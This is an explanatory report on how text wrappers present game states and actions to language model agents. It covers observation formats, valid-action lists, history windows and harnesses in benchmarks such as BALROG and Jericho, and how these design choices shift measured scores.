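# Text wrappers for game environments, and how prompt design changes the measured performance of language model agents

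## How a game is put into words for a language model

A text wrapper is the software layer that lets a language model, which takes in and produces text, play a game. Game programs work with data such as coordinates, object codes and a number for the player's health. The wrapper describes the state of the game in words for the model, then converts the model's written reply into an action the game can carry out. Researchers use these set-ups to test how well models plan, explore and act over many steps.

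Whoever writes the wrapper also decides what to tell the model about the game, including which commands exist, what counts as winning, and what advice comes with the rules. Two teams can therefore run the same model on the same game and give it quite different problems.

### From parser games to grid worlds

The earliest games of this kind needed hardly any wrapper because they were already text. Interactive fiction, which *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) dates to the 1970s, describes a scene in prose and waits for the player to type a command. In *Zork*, the best-known example, the player starts in a field beside a white house and a mailbox, types "open mailbox", and reads that there is a leaflet inside. The *parser* translates the typed words into a change in the game. It accepts any string of characters but recognises very few, and *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues,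 2018) lists finding out which commands it recognises among the biggest challenges for a player. Other text games avoid this difficulty by listing options to choose from.

TextWorld is a program that generates new text games of adjustable difficulty. Experimenters can also make a game easier without changing the game itself, for instance by adding a full description of the state to what the player reads. A year later Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, released Jericho, which connects learning programs to games written for human players, including *Zork*. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Jericho therefore offers optional aids, such as command templates, access to the game's internal record of objects, and detection of the commands that work.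 Hausknecht and colleagues called these aids "handicaps", reported which ones each of their players used, and asked others to do the same.

Averaged over 32 games, a program that chose from a list of working commands got 10.7% of the maximum score, and one that had to assemble its commands from templates got 6.1%. The two programs also differed in design, so the list may not account for the whole gap. A player that picked at random from eleven stock commands, such as "north" and "take all", got 1.8%. The score of a player that picks uniformly at random among the actions a given wrapper offers is called a *random baseline*.

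Grid games, which take place on a flat board of discrete cells, pose a different problem because their makers built them for human eyes or for learning programs that work on numbers. The standard example is NetHack, a famously hard dungeon game. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) presents the dungeon to a program as arrays of numbers, including a map of 21 rows and 79 columns in which each entry is a code for a monster, an object or a type of floor. By default, it exposes only part of the game's internal state. A 2023 language wrapper translates these arrays into English descriptions and translates English commands back into game actions, according to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses this wrapper to play NetHack, and adds a map drawn in keyboard characters.

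Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) then put six games from these traditions behind one interface to compare language models as players. The result, *BALROG*, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Its simplest game, BabyAI, is small enough to follow move by move.

### One step of play

In BabyAI, an agent moves through rooms of eight by eight squares that contain keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colours. The agent receives a task in plain English and has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens doors.

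Take an invented game in which the task is to pick up the red ball. Inside the program the agent stands at column 2, row 3, facing the top of the board. The ball lies at column 4, row 3, a grey key lies at column 1, row 1, and walls run along column 0 and row 0. The wrapper works out where each visible thing lies relative to the agent and fills in a set of sentence templates:

> a wall 3 steps forward
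> a wall 2 steps left
> a red ball 2 steps right
> a grey key 1 step left and 2 steps forward

This text is the *observation*, which is what the model receives about the game at one step. (With some models the observation can also include an image.) The software joins it to standing instructions that state the task and explain the six commands. The whole of what the model reads is the *prompt*. Suppose the model replies "turn right". The wrapper looks for a known command in the reply, finds one, and passes the matching action to the game. The game rotates the agent, which gives a new state, and the wrapper describes that in turn:

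> a wall 3 steps left
> a wall 5 steps forward
> a red ball 2 steps forward

The text no longer mentions the key, because BabyAI shows the agent only a patch of six by six squares in front of it, and the key is now behind it. The model replies "go forward", reads that the ball is one step forward, and replies "pick up". This completes the task, and the *episode*, one play of the game from start to finish, ends after three moves.

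BALROG's BabyAI prompt describes the pickup command misleadingly. BALROG borrows its BabyAI wrapper from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023), which explains that an object "1 step forward" is directly in front of the agent, which can pick it up without moving. But BALROG's prompt says the command picks up "the object below you". A model that followed this description would first try to step onto the object, and BabyAI does not let the agent walk through objects. One of the prompt's tips mentions an object in front of the player, but it recommends "toggle". A model that wastes moves here may therefore have reasoned correctly from the prompt.

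### What the designer of a wrapper decides

Four decisions go into a wrapper, and the BabyAI game has already touched on each of them.

The designer first decides how to describe the state of the game. BALROG's wrapper for Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, lists the rules in force and the position of every object relative to the player. It leaves out the edges of the board, so a model that reads only text has to discover them by running into them. For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues judged that words alone were not enough and added a map drawn in text characters. These choices matter for other kinds of learning programs too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that in MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks built on NetHack, changing the observation can make a task significantly easier or harder.

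Wrappers also differ in how they present actions to the model. BALROG uses an *action menu*, a fixed list of the game's commands that is the same at every step. "Pick up" stays on BabyAI's menu even when there is nothing to pick up. A *valid-action list* contains only the actions that the game would accept in the current state. The wrapper has to recompute this list at every step, for example by trying out candidate commands and restoring the saved game after each one. The model then only has to choose a good action, without working out which ones are possible.

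A designer must also decide what to include about rules, goals and strategy. A *hint* is advice that goes beyond the rules, such as a strategy, a warning or part of a solution. For example, BALROG's BabyAI prompt includes the hint that repeating an action makes no sense if the observation does not change. Some information could count as either a rule or a hint. The prompt for BALROG's cooking game includes the fact that the stove is for frying and the oven is for roasting, which a player could also learn by cooking something the wrong way.

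The wrapper must also turn the model's reply into a game action. A model may write a paragraph where the game needs one word, or name a command that does not exist. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) requires a single line containing only the numbers of the chosen actions. BALROG asks for the action in words, and when it cannot use the reply, it plays a *fallback action*, a default move such as doing nothing. Carta and colleagues avoided unusable replies by computing the model's probability for each of the six commands and drawing one according to those probabilities.

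*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a grid game to the model as text. The model reads the overall goal, a view of its immediate surroundings, its energy, keys and score, and the available actions. It also reads a log of whether each move succeeded. The full map and some of the rules stay hidden, and the prompt requires the model to answer with only an action.

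Developers often add other components to the wrapper, such as a memory of earlier steps, tools, or a way to retry after an error. The *harness* is everything that surrounds the model during play, including the wrapper.

### How BALROG presents and scores its games

BALROG's six games range from tasks that take a person seconds to one that takes years to master.

| Game | What the player does | Where the text comes from | Score for one episode |
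|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows short instructions on a grid | Borrowed wrapper | 0 or 100 |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools, survives | Borrowed wrapper | Share of 22 milestones reached |
| TextWorld | Explores rooms and handles objects | The game itself | Share of subtasks completed |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by changing the rules | Wrapper written for BALROG | 0 or 100 |
| MiniHack | Finds a way through mazes, fights, pushes boulders | Borrowed wrapper | 0 or 100 |
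| NetHack | Descends through a dungeon | Borrowed wrapper | Progress, estimated from human games |

The opening prompt introduces the game and lists the commands, each with a short description. Paglieri and colleagues call this a general prompt, meaning they did not tune it to any particular model. The amount of advice varies by game. The cooking game's prompt includes a long list of tips, while the Crafter prompt names the 22 milestones and offers no tactics beyond what the command descriptions contain (for instance, that a wood pickaxe requires a nearby table and some wood).

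After the opening, the game is played as a chat. Observations arrive as user messages, and the model's earlier actions appear as its own past messages. The history holds 16 observations by default, and the sample commands on the balrog-ai code page use the same setting, though people who submit results may change it. This history is a form of memory, so it belongs to the harness. Its effect depends heavily on the length of the game. A BabyAI task takes roughly ten turns, so the model can usually see the whole episode. In NetHack, 16 observations cover only a tiny part of a full game, which takes tens of thousands of turns. To save space, BALROG also removes the inventory and the character's condition from older NetHack observations and shows them only for the current step.

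Each game generates its layouts from a *seed*, a number that fixes the random part of the game, so two set-ups can be tested on identical boards by using the same seed. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, models play each task 5 to 25 times with different seeds, and the benchmark averages the results.

All scores run from 0 to 100, but their meaning differs between games. In BabyAI, an average of 50 means that the model completed half of its episodes. In Crafter, it means that the model reached an average of 11 of the 22 milestones. For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to estimate a player's chance of winning after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level, and the score is the higher of the two estimates. A NetHack score of 50 would therefore mean reaching a point from which about half of human players go on to win, which is a far stronger performance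 than a 50 in BabyAI or Crafter.

### Why a score belongs to a model and a wrapper together

Researchers describe such games as *partially observable*: the game has a complete state, and the player never sees it directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, use this as the general picture for language models acting in simulated environments. Write *s*ₜ for the state of the game at step *t*, W for the half of the wrapper that describes states, P for the half that reads replies, and I for the standing instructions. In the simplest case, one step of play is then:

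- *o*ₜ = W(*s*ₜ): the wrapper turns the state into an observation.
- *a*ₜ ~ π( · | I, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ): the model π produces a reply, with probabilities that depend on the instructions and on the observations and replies so far.
- *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ T( · | *s*ₜ, P(*a*ₜ)): the game's rules T determine the next state from the current state and the action that the wrapper read out of the reply.

The state *s*ₜ does not appear in the second line. If two different states lead to the same text, the model's probabilities for its next reply are the same in both, however capable it is. In the invented BabyAI game, the second observation would have read the same if the board had never contained a grey key. A model can tell the two boards apart if its history still includes the first observation. Without that history, it would have to turn round and look, which takes extra moves that are needed only because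 of the set-up.

P also affects the score. If the model writes "I will pick up the ball" and the wrapper accepts only the words "pick up", the game receives a different action from the one the model chose. The average score over many episodes therefore depends on the game and on π, W, P and I together, so it measures the model and the whole harness as a pair. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) likewise describes a score as a property of a model–harness pair, for agents that do medical work.

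Researchers disagree about how much the wrapper affects performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often determines performance more than the model does. Much of their evidence comes from programming benchmarks, where changing the harness sometimes raised or lowered a model's score by ten points or more. Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and how well it suited the particular model. That is much less than Zhang and colleagues' claim would suggest, but Wang and colleagues tested smaller, openly available models, not the leading ones the claim concerns.

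Neither result is about games. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) reports a more relevant test, 72 board-game matches in which two models played under two ready-made harnesses. DSV4-Flash scored 58.3% under both harnesses, while Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3% under OpenCode and 63.9% under Qwen Code, so the order of the two models reversed. Qwen3.8-Flash gained 30.6 points relative to DSV4-Flash from the change to Qwen Code, but the uncertainty range on that figure runs from −5.6 to 69.4, and with so few matches the reversal could be chance.

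## Writing the game state as text

Wrappers can present the same game state to a model in several ways. The BabyAI wrapper writes sentences that describe the state relative to the player. Other wrappers list the coordinates of every object or print a *character map*, in which each square of the board becomes one symbol. Some provide *structured data*, which stores facts under named fields in a data format such as JSON. Models that accept images can also receive a picture of the board, usually with text. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 grid tasks, produces five versions of every state, so an experimenter can change the description without changing the game.

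### One board in three forms

Take an invented board, five columns wide and four rows high, on which the player moves up, down, left or right. The player must fetch a key and carry it to a door. A wall runs down the middle column from the top edge and stops one square short of the bottom. A wrapper that writes relative sentences might produce this:

```
a wall 1 step right
a key 2 steps right
a door 3 steps right and 2 steps up
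```

A wrapper that gives coordinates would print column and row numbers. In JSON, the same numbers would appear under labels such as "player" and "key".

```
Board: 5 columns, 4 rows. (1,1) is the top left square.
player (2,3)
key (4,3)
door (5,1)
walls (3,1) (3,2) (3,3)
```

The character map needs a legend:

```
. . # . D
. . # . .
. @ # K .
. . . . .

@ player   K key   D door   # wall   . floor
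```

The shortest way to the key is down, right, right, up. The first version gives the distances, so the model only has to notice that the wall lies between it and the key. But this wrapper mentions only the nearest wall in each direction, so the text doesn't show that the wall ends just above the bottom row. The model can't work this out by reasoning, so it has to try a direction and see what happens.

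The coordinates leave nothing out, but the model must work out distances and directions from them. It has to subtract 2 from 4 to find that the key is two columns to the right, and remember that row numbers increase downwards, so the door in row 1 is above the player in row 3. To plan a route, it must check each square along the way against the list of walls, which includes (3,3) but not (3,4).

A person can see a gap in the map at once, but a language model reads the map as one long string. The square to the player's right is the next symbol, while the square above the player is a full row earlier, and the model has to work out which symbol that is. Models also read text in chunks called *tokens*, which need not match the squares. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) found that with chess boards, several common models read a full stop and the line break after it as one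 token, but a letter "p" and a line break as two. Rows that look equally long on a screen can therefore contain different numbers of tokens.

### What a wrapper can drop or add

A wrapper can omit information that a human player would see on the screen. The three sentences above, for example, omit where the lower end of the wall is. If the wall ran all the way to the bottom, the player could never reach the key, but the sentences would be the same. A designer can look for such gaps by checking that two states that call for different moves have different descriptions.

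Real wrappers also have gaps of this kind. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) shows the survival game Craftax as a character map that uses one symbol for both grass and path, and a creature's symbol hides the ground beneath it. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns 23 Atari games into sentences by reading labelled values, such as positions and scores, from the game's memory. The model gets no information about anything on the screen that has no label.

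The opposite error is to add conclusions that the model should have drawn itself, such as distances. BALROG's BabyAI wrapper also adds a sentence beginning "You carry a" whenever the agent holds something, which the model could have remembered from picking it up. One component of TextAtari describes each change in the game by giving the previous state, the move, any reward and the new state, so the model does not have to compare two observations to see what its move did. Names can also reveal how an object behaves, and TextAtari has a version that replaces words such as "ghost" with "item".

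Whether such help counts as an error depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. A study of long-term planning can reasonably supply distances. If a study of spatial reasoning supplies them, its results partly measure the wrapper's arithmetic.

### Grid games in symbols

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 118 arcade and puzzle games drawn as character maps. Each prompt also contained a legend, the rules in English, the available actions and the player's position, but nothing about earlier steps. The model won 10.27% of the time. On average, only half of its moves counted as meaningful, which excludes doing nothing, walking into walls and undoing a recent move.

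These figures alone cannot show whether the map was the obstacle. A second experiment is more informative because it gave six models the same kind of prompt on six games, with five levels per game and five attempts per level. GPT-4o-mini won 8% of its attempts at Aliens, 4% at Escape and none at the other four games. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, won 80% at Aliens, 72% at Zelda, 52% at Sokoban and 44% at Escape. The prompts evidently contained enough information to win those four games, so much of GPT-4o-mini's failure came from the model rather than the prompt. Neither model ever won Boulderdash or Realsokoban, and the conventional search programs that Li and colleagues ran for comparison also failed at Realsokoban.

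Some of the models' mistakes look like misreadings of the map. They confused rows with columns, mistook up for down, and treated distant objects as neighbours because they were on the same line. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by tagging objects with their positions, for example "row=3, col=4". They tested the tags on GPT-4o-mini with 25 episodes per game. Its wins rose from zero to two in Aliens and from zero to one in Escape, and stayed at zero in the other games. These differences were not statistically significant.

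This is weak evidence against coordinate tags. GPT-4o-mini won no games without them, so it would have needed at least six wins in 25 with them for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A model that sometimes wins without the tags would have made the test more sensitive.

The sample prompt also appears to omit the direction the player is facing. It states that a direction command may only turn the player, in which case the model may have to repeat the command. But the map marks the player only as "a", and the prompt doesn't include the model's previous move, so the model cannot tell whether the player has already turned. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, which uses the same collection of games, replaces each symbol on the map with a word, so the model doesn't have to look symbols up in a legend.

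### Experiments that change the format

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, came closest to changing only the format. The game took place on a five-by-five grid with a player, a goal and no obstacles. Martorell described it in six ways: two using coordinates (JSON and chess notation), two using maps (one of symbols, one of words) and two using prose. All six contained the same information. Six models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, played 100 games in each format.

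Models of every size did best with coordinates. The difference was largest for the mid-sized models. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of games with JSON coordinates, but its best result without coordinates was 30%, with the symbol map. The smallest models mostly did no better than random play, at around 10%. The two largest succeeded in more than 74% of games in every format, and the 90-billion-parameter model reached 98% with JSON.

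Some of the variation is noise. In a separate experiment with the same grid and JSON, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 59% of the time instead of 66%. But that seven-point difference is far too small to explain the gap between 66% and 30%.

The task favours coordinates because it has no obstacles, so any move that brings the player closer to the goal is correct. A model can find such a move by comparing two pairs of numbers. On the invented board above, the same method would move the player into the wall.

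Creus Castanyer and colleagues got the reverse result in Craftax. They compared their character map with a picture of the game and with the game's original text description, which lists the contents of every visible square by its coordinates. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the map, 3.7% with the picture and 0.3% with the coordinate list. The two other models they tested also scored highest with the map. Each score is an average over only five episodes.

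The model had two positions to compare in Martorell's game, but in Craftax it must piece together its surroundings from a list of 99 entries. The Craftax formats also differ in content. The text accompanying the map gives the player's absolute position on the floor, which helps the player return to a place. The original description gives positions only relative to the player, though it does name the ground beneath a creature. Some of the map's advantage may therefore come from extra information rather than its layout.

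*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) also found that the map worked best. Llama 3 70B gave hints to a separate learning program in a grid world, and of four ways to describe the state, the character map led to the most reliable hints. The Llama family did best with coordinates in Martorell's game, so the best format may well depend on the game.

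Layout can matter even when the choice between map and coordinates is fixed. Martorell found that models usually did somewhat better with JSON than with chess notation, although both give coordinates. Martorell also cites earlier work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes in prompt formatting alone notably changed behaviour. The effect also varies by model. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that o4-mini did 15% better when ordinary letters replaced Unicode chess symbols on the board, while Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with both.

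When a model plays badly in some format, it may have misread the board, or it may have read the board correctly and then chosen badly. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) distinguishes these cases with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information out of a model's internal activity. The probes classified each of 25 squares as free, blocked or not yet revealed. They were right for 96 to 98% of squares, and got the entire map right in 72 to 80% of cases. Guessing the most common label for each square was right for about 61% of squares and never got the entire map right. Martorell also recovered information about the grid from every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in all six formats, including two in which the model won fewer than 20% of its games. A clearer description might not help such models much, because their difficulty comes after reading the board.

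### Pictures beside or instead of text

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues ran seven models on BALROG twice, once with text alone and once with text plus a picture of the current state. Most did no better with the picture, and several did worse. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the larger models on two games.

| Model | BabyAI, text | BabyAI, text and picture | Crafter, text | Crafter, text and picture |
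|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 62.0 | 33.1 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 82.0 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 | 58.4 | 30.2 | 33.5 |

The overall averages are harder to compare because only the text average includes TextWorld, which has no pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because Google's software rejected the prompts as unsafe. Without TextWorld, its text average would rise from 21.0 to 25.2, close to its 25.8 with pictures. GPT-4o does worse with pictures either way. It averages 22.6 with them, compared with 32.3 on text, or about 31 if TextWorld is left out.

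GPT-4o scored lower with the picture even though Paglieri and colleagues had kept the text in the prompt, which gave it a description it could already use. They suspected that Crafter's flat graphics were unfamiliar to the models, and redrew the game with three-dimensional graphics from Minecraft. This did not help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 37.3 to 25.5.

They concluded that models were far from making reliable decisions based on vision. That was a fair assessment of models from 2024, and some later models had the same trouble. *VisGym* (2026) presented four puzzles either as pictures or as character drawings, and GPT-5 often solved three to four times as many from the character drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with characters on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the remaining two. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B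 solved about 10% of puzzles from text and 2.8% when it also received pictures. Text can also help a model that learns from pictures. *Gym-V* (2026) found that adding a written caption to the image improved training in all four games and puzzles it tested.

Newer models can play very well from pictures. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark's score rewards finishing levels in as few actions as first-time human players. The organisers reported a score of 13.33 when the model read each board as a grid of colour numbers. The model scored 47.32 when *VISTA* replaced the grids with pictures in the organisers' own set-up, and 99.00 after *VISTA* added longer time limits, notes, a memory of earlier pictures and tools for examining them.

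With all those additions in place, going back to text grids made little difference to the score, because the better harness made up for the weaker format. The main remaining difference was the number of tokens, about 4,000 for a text grid and about 308 for a picture.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better with pictures than with text in ARC-AGI-3, but better with text in Craftax. A likely reason is that the text describes the two games very differently. An ARC-AGI-3 board has 4,096 squares, and the text gives only a colour number for each, so the model has to work out the shapes itself. The Craftax map has 99 squares and a legend that names what is on them, so the model doesn't have to recognise a tree or lava in a picture.

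Leading models still make mistakes on easy questions most often when they have to recognise things in pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, some with pictures. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The exam uses only questions that at least one model had failed, so its results are better evidence of where errors fall than of how common they are in everyday use.

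Other tests also find visual weaknesses in models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts to perception, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent problems across 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Rare misreadings matter more in a game than in an exam because the player looks at the board so often. A model that misread 2% of pictures, independently each time, would have a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without a misreading. Many misreadings would do no harm, but in a puzzle like Sokoban one wrong push can make the level unwinnable.

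### How much of the past to include

GVGAI-LLM gives the model no history, so it tests whether the model can choose a good move from the current position alone. Leaving out history suits games that show the whole board, though the model may still repeat a move that has just failed. In a game with hidden areas, the model also cannot use what it saw in the last room. Li and colleagues tried including up to 20,000 tokens of earlier states, moves and conversation. In most games the models won no more often, their mistakes compounded, and the cost rose, so the researchers went back to prompts without history.

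A fixed window of recent observations, such as BALROG's 16, tests short-term memory and makes the result depend on whether the important facts fall inside the window. An agent that passes a locked door and finds the key 20 steps later no longer has the door in its prompt. If the prompt includes the full history, the door is still there, but the model must find it in a text that grows with every move and may eventually exceed what the model can read at once.

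Harnesses deal with that limit by summarising the past or letting the model look things up. In Han and colleagues' experiments, keeping one continuous conversation, which the model condensed when it ran out of room, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.66 to 65.82. Written notes, with instructions on using them, raised it to 70.05. The largest gain came when the harness stored every past picture and let the model choose which to retrieve, which raised the score to 94.10. The same change let the model enlarge parts of a picture, so memory may not explain the whole gain. This set-up also tests whether the model can identify which part of the past it needs.

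In Craftax, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared a plain conversation history with a harness that keeps a list of landmarks, a summary of explored areas and a scratchpad for plans. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 15.8% of the maximum reward with the harness, while its results with the plain history levelled off near 11%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, tested at a lower effort, did better with the plain history. The harness also includes advice for each floor of the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory.

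Two histories of the same length can also differ in content. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, studied games in which several players repeatedly choose a route. They varied how much the history revealed about the players' moves, how much it revealed about their rewards, and whether it gave the full record or a summary. These choices changed how the models played. If the history shows the players' routes but not their rewards, for example, a model has to infer which routes earned more.

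## Telling the model which actions it can take

A wrapper has to describe the game and convey what the player can do in it. Suppose the player in a text game stands in a cellar with a locked door, a lamp and a staircase, and holds a brass key and an iron key. Only the brass key fits the door. A wrapper could present the player's options in at least four ways.

| Form | What the model reads | What it still has to work out |
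|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Type a command." | Which verbs the game knows, how to phrase them, and everything in the rows below |
| Action menu | go, take, drop, unlock, examine | What each command does and requires |
| Menu with descriptions | The same menu, with lines such as "unlock: opens a lock if you hold the right key" | Which commands would work now, and on which objects |
| Valid-action list | go up; take lamp; drop brass key; drop iron key; unlock door with brass key | Which of the five to choose |

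Researchers use all four approaches. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 122 text adventures, uses free text. Its prompt asks for one short phrase per turn and suggests typing "help" when stuck. That command prints 13 command templates in ALFWorld, a game of household chores, and 26 in ScienceWorld, a game of school science experiments, so a model that uses it still gets a menu. Cui and colleagues wanted to see what models could find out for themselves, and they criticise BALROG for supplying information that a player would otherwise have to discover.

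BALROG's menus include short descriptions of the actions, while the original BabyAI prompt by Carta and colleagues only names the six commands. Valid-action lists are common in work with Jericho. The prompt in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a list and forbids any other command. In *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025), the model replies only with the number of a listed action, so it never has to phrase a command.

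### How Jericho finds the valid actions

Jericho builds its valid-action list by trial and error, using a procedure that Hausknecht and colleagues set out in full:

1. Save the game.
2. Collect the objects the player could act on, either by picking nouns out of the description or by reading the game's internal record of objects.
3. Take a command template, such as "unlock ___ with ___", and fill the blanks with two of those objects.
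4. Send the command to the game, and keep it if the world changed.
5. Restore the saved game and try the next combination, until no templates or objects remain.

In the cellar, "unlock door with iron key" would not change the game world, so the procedure would drop it. "Unlock door with brass key" would unlock the door, so the procedure would add the command to the list. Restoring the saved game would lock the door again.

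A typical game has about 200 templates with up to two blanks each. With eight objects in reach, the procedure may have to test as many as 200 × 8 × 8 = 12,800 commands before the model makes one move. Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, warn that generating the list makes Jericho much slower. The procedure also requires a game that can save, restore and report whether anything changed, which many programs outside research cannot do.

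The procedure effectively tries every possible move one turn ahead and tells the model which ones had an effect. A human player could learn this only by using up turns, and some of those moves might break an object or kill the character.

The list also omits some useful commands. Hausknecht and colleagues define a valid action as one that the parser recognises and that changes the state of the game. A command such as "examine lamp" usually changes nothing, so it doesn't qualify, even though it may be what a careful player would do next. Their own list-based player issued "look" and "inventory" on a saved copy of the game, which gave it some of this information without using a turn. The procedure can also miss a working command if its effect appears only in variables outside the record of objects. Hausknecht and colleagues consider this rare, but a model told to choose only from the list could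 not use such a command even if it would otherwise have generated it.

"Valid" has a looser meaning in other games. The lists that come with TextWorld include "look", "inventory" and "examine". Two studies that both provide valid actions may therefore provide different kinds of lists.

### What a list gives away

Gontier and colleagues estimate the vocabulary of a text adventure at about 2,000 words. That allows 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible four-word commands, compared with 240 billion for a vocabulary of 700 words. Giving the model a list of valid actions might reduce its options to ten.

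Suppose a puzzle has one solution, five commands long, and the list always has ten entries. A player that picks at random from the list has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly at each step, so it gets all five right once in 100,000 tries. Picking at random from all four-word commands would succeed about once in 10⁶⁶ tries.

The figure of one in 100,000 applies only if a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. If a wrong choice only wastes a turn, the random player needs ten turns on average to find each correct command. It would solve the puzzle in 50 turns on average and have a 57% chance of finishing within 50 turns, a common limit in ALFWorld. An agent could thus achieve a respectable-looking success rate without any understanding, so a score obtained with a list should be reported with a random baseline.

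The comparison with 10⁶⁶ overstates how much the list helps, however, because no language model types words at random. A model that reads about a locked door will probably try to unlock it even without the list. The list may help such a model more through what its commands reveal about the game.

The cellar list contains "unlock door with brass key" but nothing about the iron key, so it gives away the answer to the puzzle. In *Zork*, a large rug in the living room hides a trap door. The room's description gives a player no particular reason to touch the rug, but a short list that includes "move rug" suggests moving it. If the wrapper takes its objects from the game's internal record, the list could even include something that the text has not yet mentioned.

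A list of valid actions can also reveal the game's rules. In ALFWorld, the player can carry only one object, and the game answers every failed command with "Nothing happens". Cui and colleagues found that models often picked up something loosely related to the task, then tried to pick up the object they needed and didn't infer that they had to put the first one down. A valid-action list would contain no "take" commands while the player was holding something. A model could infer the rule from this, or follow it just by choosing from the list.

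### Generating the candidates instead

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) produced a short list of commands without getting it from the simulator. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures, excluding the games used for testing. The resulting model, CALM, takes the latest observations and the last command and generates the 30 commands a person would be most likely to type next. A separate program chooses among them and learns which choices lead to a higher game score. A filter trained on the games' replies removes commands that appear to have failed.

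Yao and colleagues compared four players on 28 Jericho games:

| Player | Use of the true valid-action list | Average share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | None | 5.6% |
| CALM with a learning program | None | 9.4% |
| KG-A2C, which builds a map of facts about the game | To guide its training | 10.8% |
| DRRN, the same kind of learning program that CALM used | Chooses from it at every step | 13.0% |

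CALM and DRRN are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in where their candidate actions come from. DRRN, which was given the true list of valid actions, scored 3.6 points higher on average. But CALM beat both agents that were given the list on eight of the 28 games. In *Detective*, it scored 289.7 out of 360, while the other two scored about 200.

Yao and colleagues suggest that Jericho's list of valid commands is too long. It includes commands like "throw egg at sword" because they change the world, but hardly any human player would type them. CALM leaves out such commands, so the learning program wastes less time on them. CALM may also have found working commands that Jericho's test had missed.

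Without the transcripts, GPT-2 failed to write commands that the games could parse. Current models can write plausible commands without special training, so free text should hurt their performance much less than it hurt GPT-2's. But Cui and colleagues report that weaker models made no progress because they could not phrase commands in a way the games could parse. In free text, a low score may therefore reflect trouble with the parser more than with the puzzles.

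### The length and order of the list

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of commands that CALM proposed. The average score was 5.6% with 10 candidates, 9.6% with 20, 9.4% with 30, and 9.2% with 40. The ten most likely commands were mostly simple ones, like "east", and left out longer ones that puzzles often require, such as "open case with key". Going beyond 20 made little difference on average, although the best number varied from game to game. Most of these variants had only one run, so the small differences mean little. A player that picked at random from the 30 candidates scored 1.8%, so in these games an agent also needed a good way to choose among sensible commands.

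In that experiment, a separate program made the choice. A language model that reads the whole list itself may have more trouble as the list grows. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with one correct answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. The tasks came from question answering, medicine and science, not games. In every model family they tested, accuracy fell as the number of options rose, even when the models reasoned step by step.

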